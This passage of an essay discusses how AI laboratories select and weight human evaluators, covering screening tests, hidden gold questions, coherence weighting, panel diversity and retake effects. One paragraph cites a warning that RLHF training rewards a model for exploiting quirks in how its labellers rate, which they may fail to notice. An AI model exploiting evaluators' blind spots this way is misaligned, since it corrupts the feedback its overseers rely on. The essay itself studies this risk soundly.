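*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also considers what is lost by stopping to ask for feedback. Its program recommended research conferences to a student and could pause to ask one of three simulated professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. The program earned more reward when it chose the professor than when it was assigned one at random. With a random professor, it typically failed to find the best conference. It also did better when it decided when to ask than when it collected all its feedback at the start.

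These two studies assume that teachers want the same thing, and they give each teacher a single β for all questions. They therefore can't represent Ana, who would need a high β for medicine and a low one for law. Barnett and colleagues suggest letting β vary as a next step. So far, research on choosing teachers handles either specialisms or costs, but a laboratory has to deal with both.

### What each option assumes and costs

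| Option | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One general screening test | People keep their rank order in every domain | One test per person |
| A test in each domain | Test items resemble the real work | Known answers and testing time in every domain |
| Training in the domain | People can learn to spot the errors from examples | Known answers, explanations and paid practice |
| Assignment by specialty | Credentials predict accuracy at judging AI outputs | Specialists' pay |
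| Weights shrunk towards equality | The laboratory can roughly estimate the cross-domain correlation | Some past scores |

Specialists' pay makes long tests hard to afford. The annotators in *Cheems* completed about 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day. At that pace, a 320-item test, which measures one person's accuracy to within about five percentage points, would take 64 hours and cost $16,000 per person per domain at $250 an hour. A 25-item test would cost $1,250 but measure accuracy much less precisely.

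Hidden gold questions spread this testing over ordinary work. If a tenth of the items have known answers, an evaluator will have answered 320 gold questions after 3,200 items, which takes 80 working days at the same pace. This suits a laboratory that keeps its evaluators for months, but it doesn't help decide whom to hire.

Training can quickly prove worth the effort on simple tasks, as the experiments with crowd workers showed. In harder domains, it may teach people to agree with the researchers without making them more accurate. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a project in which 70 full-time workers judged whether a chatbot's responses were harmful. Over two months of close work with the researchers, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers had also found their original criteria too simple, so clearer definitions may explain part of the rise. The training succeeded if the goal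 was to apply the researchers' own standard, but the higher agreement doesn't show that the workers became better at recognising harm that the researchers themselves would miss.

A general screening test is still useful because carelessness lowers accuracy in every domain, but the test is better for removing people who don't try than for ranking the rest. For a new domain with some known answers, it is most sensible to assign people by specialty, give them a short test in the domain, and shrink their scores toward the average. The laboratory can then let the weights differ more as supervisors answer more hidden gold questions.

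### When a domain has no gold questions

Without known answers, a laboratory can't test supervisors' accuracy directly, so it should start with qualified people and give their judgments equal weight. It can also create some known answers by planting errors in work that specialists have approved, though these may be easier to find than the errors a model makes.

Another option is coherence weighting, which gives more influence to people whose own judgements are consistent with each other. To test this, an evaluator might judge a claim one day and its opposite another day, or give probabilities that should add up to 100%. Superforecasters' better performance on probability puzzles suggests that coherence and accuracy can go together, but that research didn't involve weighting judgements of AI outputs.

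A simple model shows when coherence should work. Suppose an evaluator knows the answer to a share *k* of yes-or-no questions, holds a mistaken belief on a share *m*, and guesses on the rest. The evaluator sees each claim and its opposite far enough apart to guess afresh each time:

*accuracy = k + ½(1 − k − m)*

*consistency = k + m + ½(1 − k − m)*

Consistency is higher than accuracy by exactly *m*. The laboratory can use consistency to measure accuracy without knowing the answers if nobody holds mistaken beliefs, but otherwise consistency overstates accuracy, most of all for the people who are confidently wrong most often.

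| Evaluator, legal answers | Knows | Mistaken | Guesses | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Ben and Cleo | 40% | 0% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

In this example, Ana is the least accurate but the most consistent, perhaps because she applies medical rules to legal questions. Weights based on consistency would be 1.39 for her and 0.85 for each of the others. Ben and Cleo could still outvote her, so the panel's accuracy would stay at 74.2%. But if Ana knew 45% of the answers and was mistaken about 35%, her consistency would be 90%, which would give her enough weight to decide every case despite an accuracy of 55%.

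Coherence is therefore more useful for finding guessers, who contradict themselves about half the time, than for identifying the best evaluator. Weighting people by their agreement with one another, as Huang and colleagues did, has a similar weakness when many people share a mistake. In a domain with no gold questions, a laboratory should remove the people who keep contradicting themselves and weight the rest equally, except for a specialist whose advantage is already well established, such as the dermatologist among lay people.

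### Should a laboratory use only its top scorers?

Selecting only the people with the highest test scores may produce a group that makes the same mistakes, because top scorers may have similar training. If three top scorers are each 80% accurate but are all wrong on the same 15% of items, and their other mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. Three people who are each 75% accurate, but whose mistakes are all independent, do just as well.

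*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, warns against evaluating a model with the same people who trained it. Training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how those people label, and they would have trouble noticing. OpenAI's later InstructGPT results are somewhat reassuring. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors predicted the preferences of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This suggests that the groups mostly shared the same preferences, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that all five made.

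A laboratory can reduce this risk without lowering its standards by setting a minimum score and then choosing people from different backgrounds among those who pass, with preference for people who miss different gold questions. It can also get a second opinion from outside the main group. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, used three vendor annotators per language and added a separate expert for 43 of them. Comparing the two sets of ratings helped the researchers find serious errors and blind spots.

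Selecting by score is more clearly wrong when the authority of ratings comes from who gives them. As Coyne argues, people can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public. Removing those who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose of asking them. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors couldn't have claimed to represent the public. Among the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups.

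Representation and diversity can also require different panels. A representative panel includes groups in proportion to their numbers. Coyne argues that a wide range of people matters more when the aim is to discover whether a response could harm someone, because people in different situations notice different harms.

This objection doesn't apply to questions of fact, and Coyne recommends dividing a task into parts and assigning them to different people. For an AI's answer to a dying patient, doctors with good track records could check the prognosis and drug doses, while a representative panel could decide how blunt the answer should be. The parts won't always be easy to separate, since how to describe a small chance of survival is partly a medical question and partly a question of values.

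People can also pass a test by retaking it, without becoming better at the job. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, someone who is 70% accurate has a 24% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 56% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh questions. If the questions stay the same, the person can remember them. For the same reason, items that a laboratory has used for training, as in the trial for *XToM*, can't measure accuracy afterwards.

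Laboratories can limit retakes, replace questions regularly and hide gold questions in ordinary work so that supervisors can't tell which items are being scored. Writing new questions is expensive in specialist domains, but laboratories would need some anyway whenever a new model makes different mistakes.
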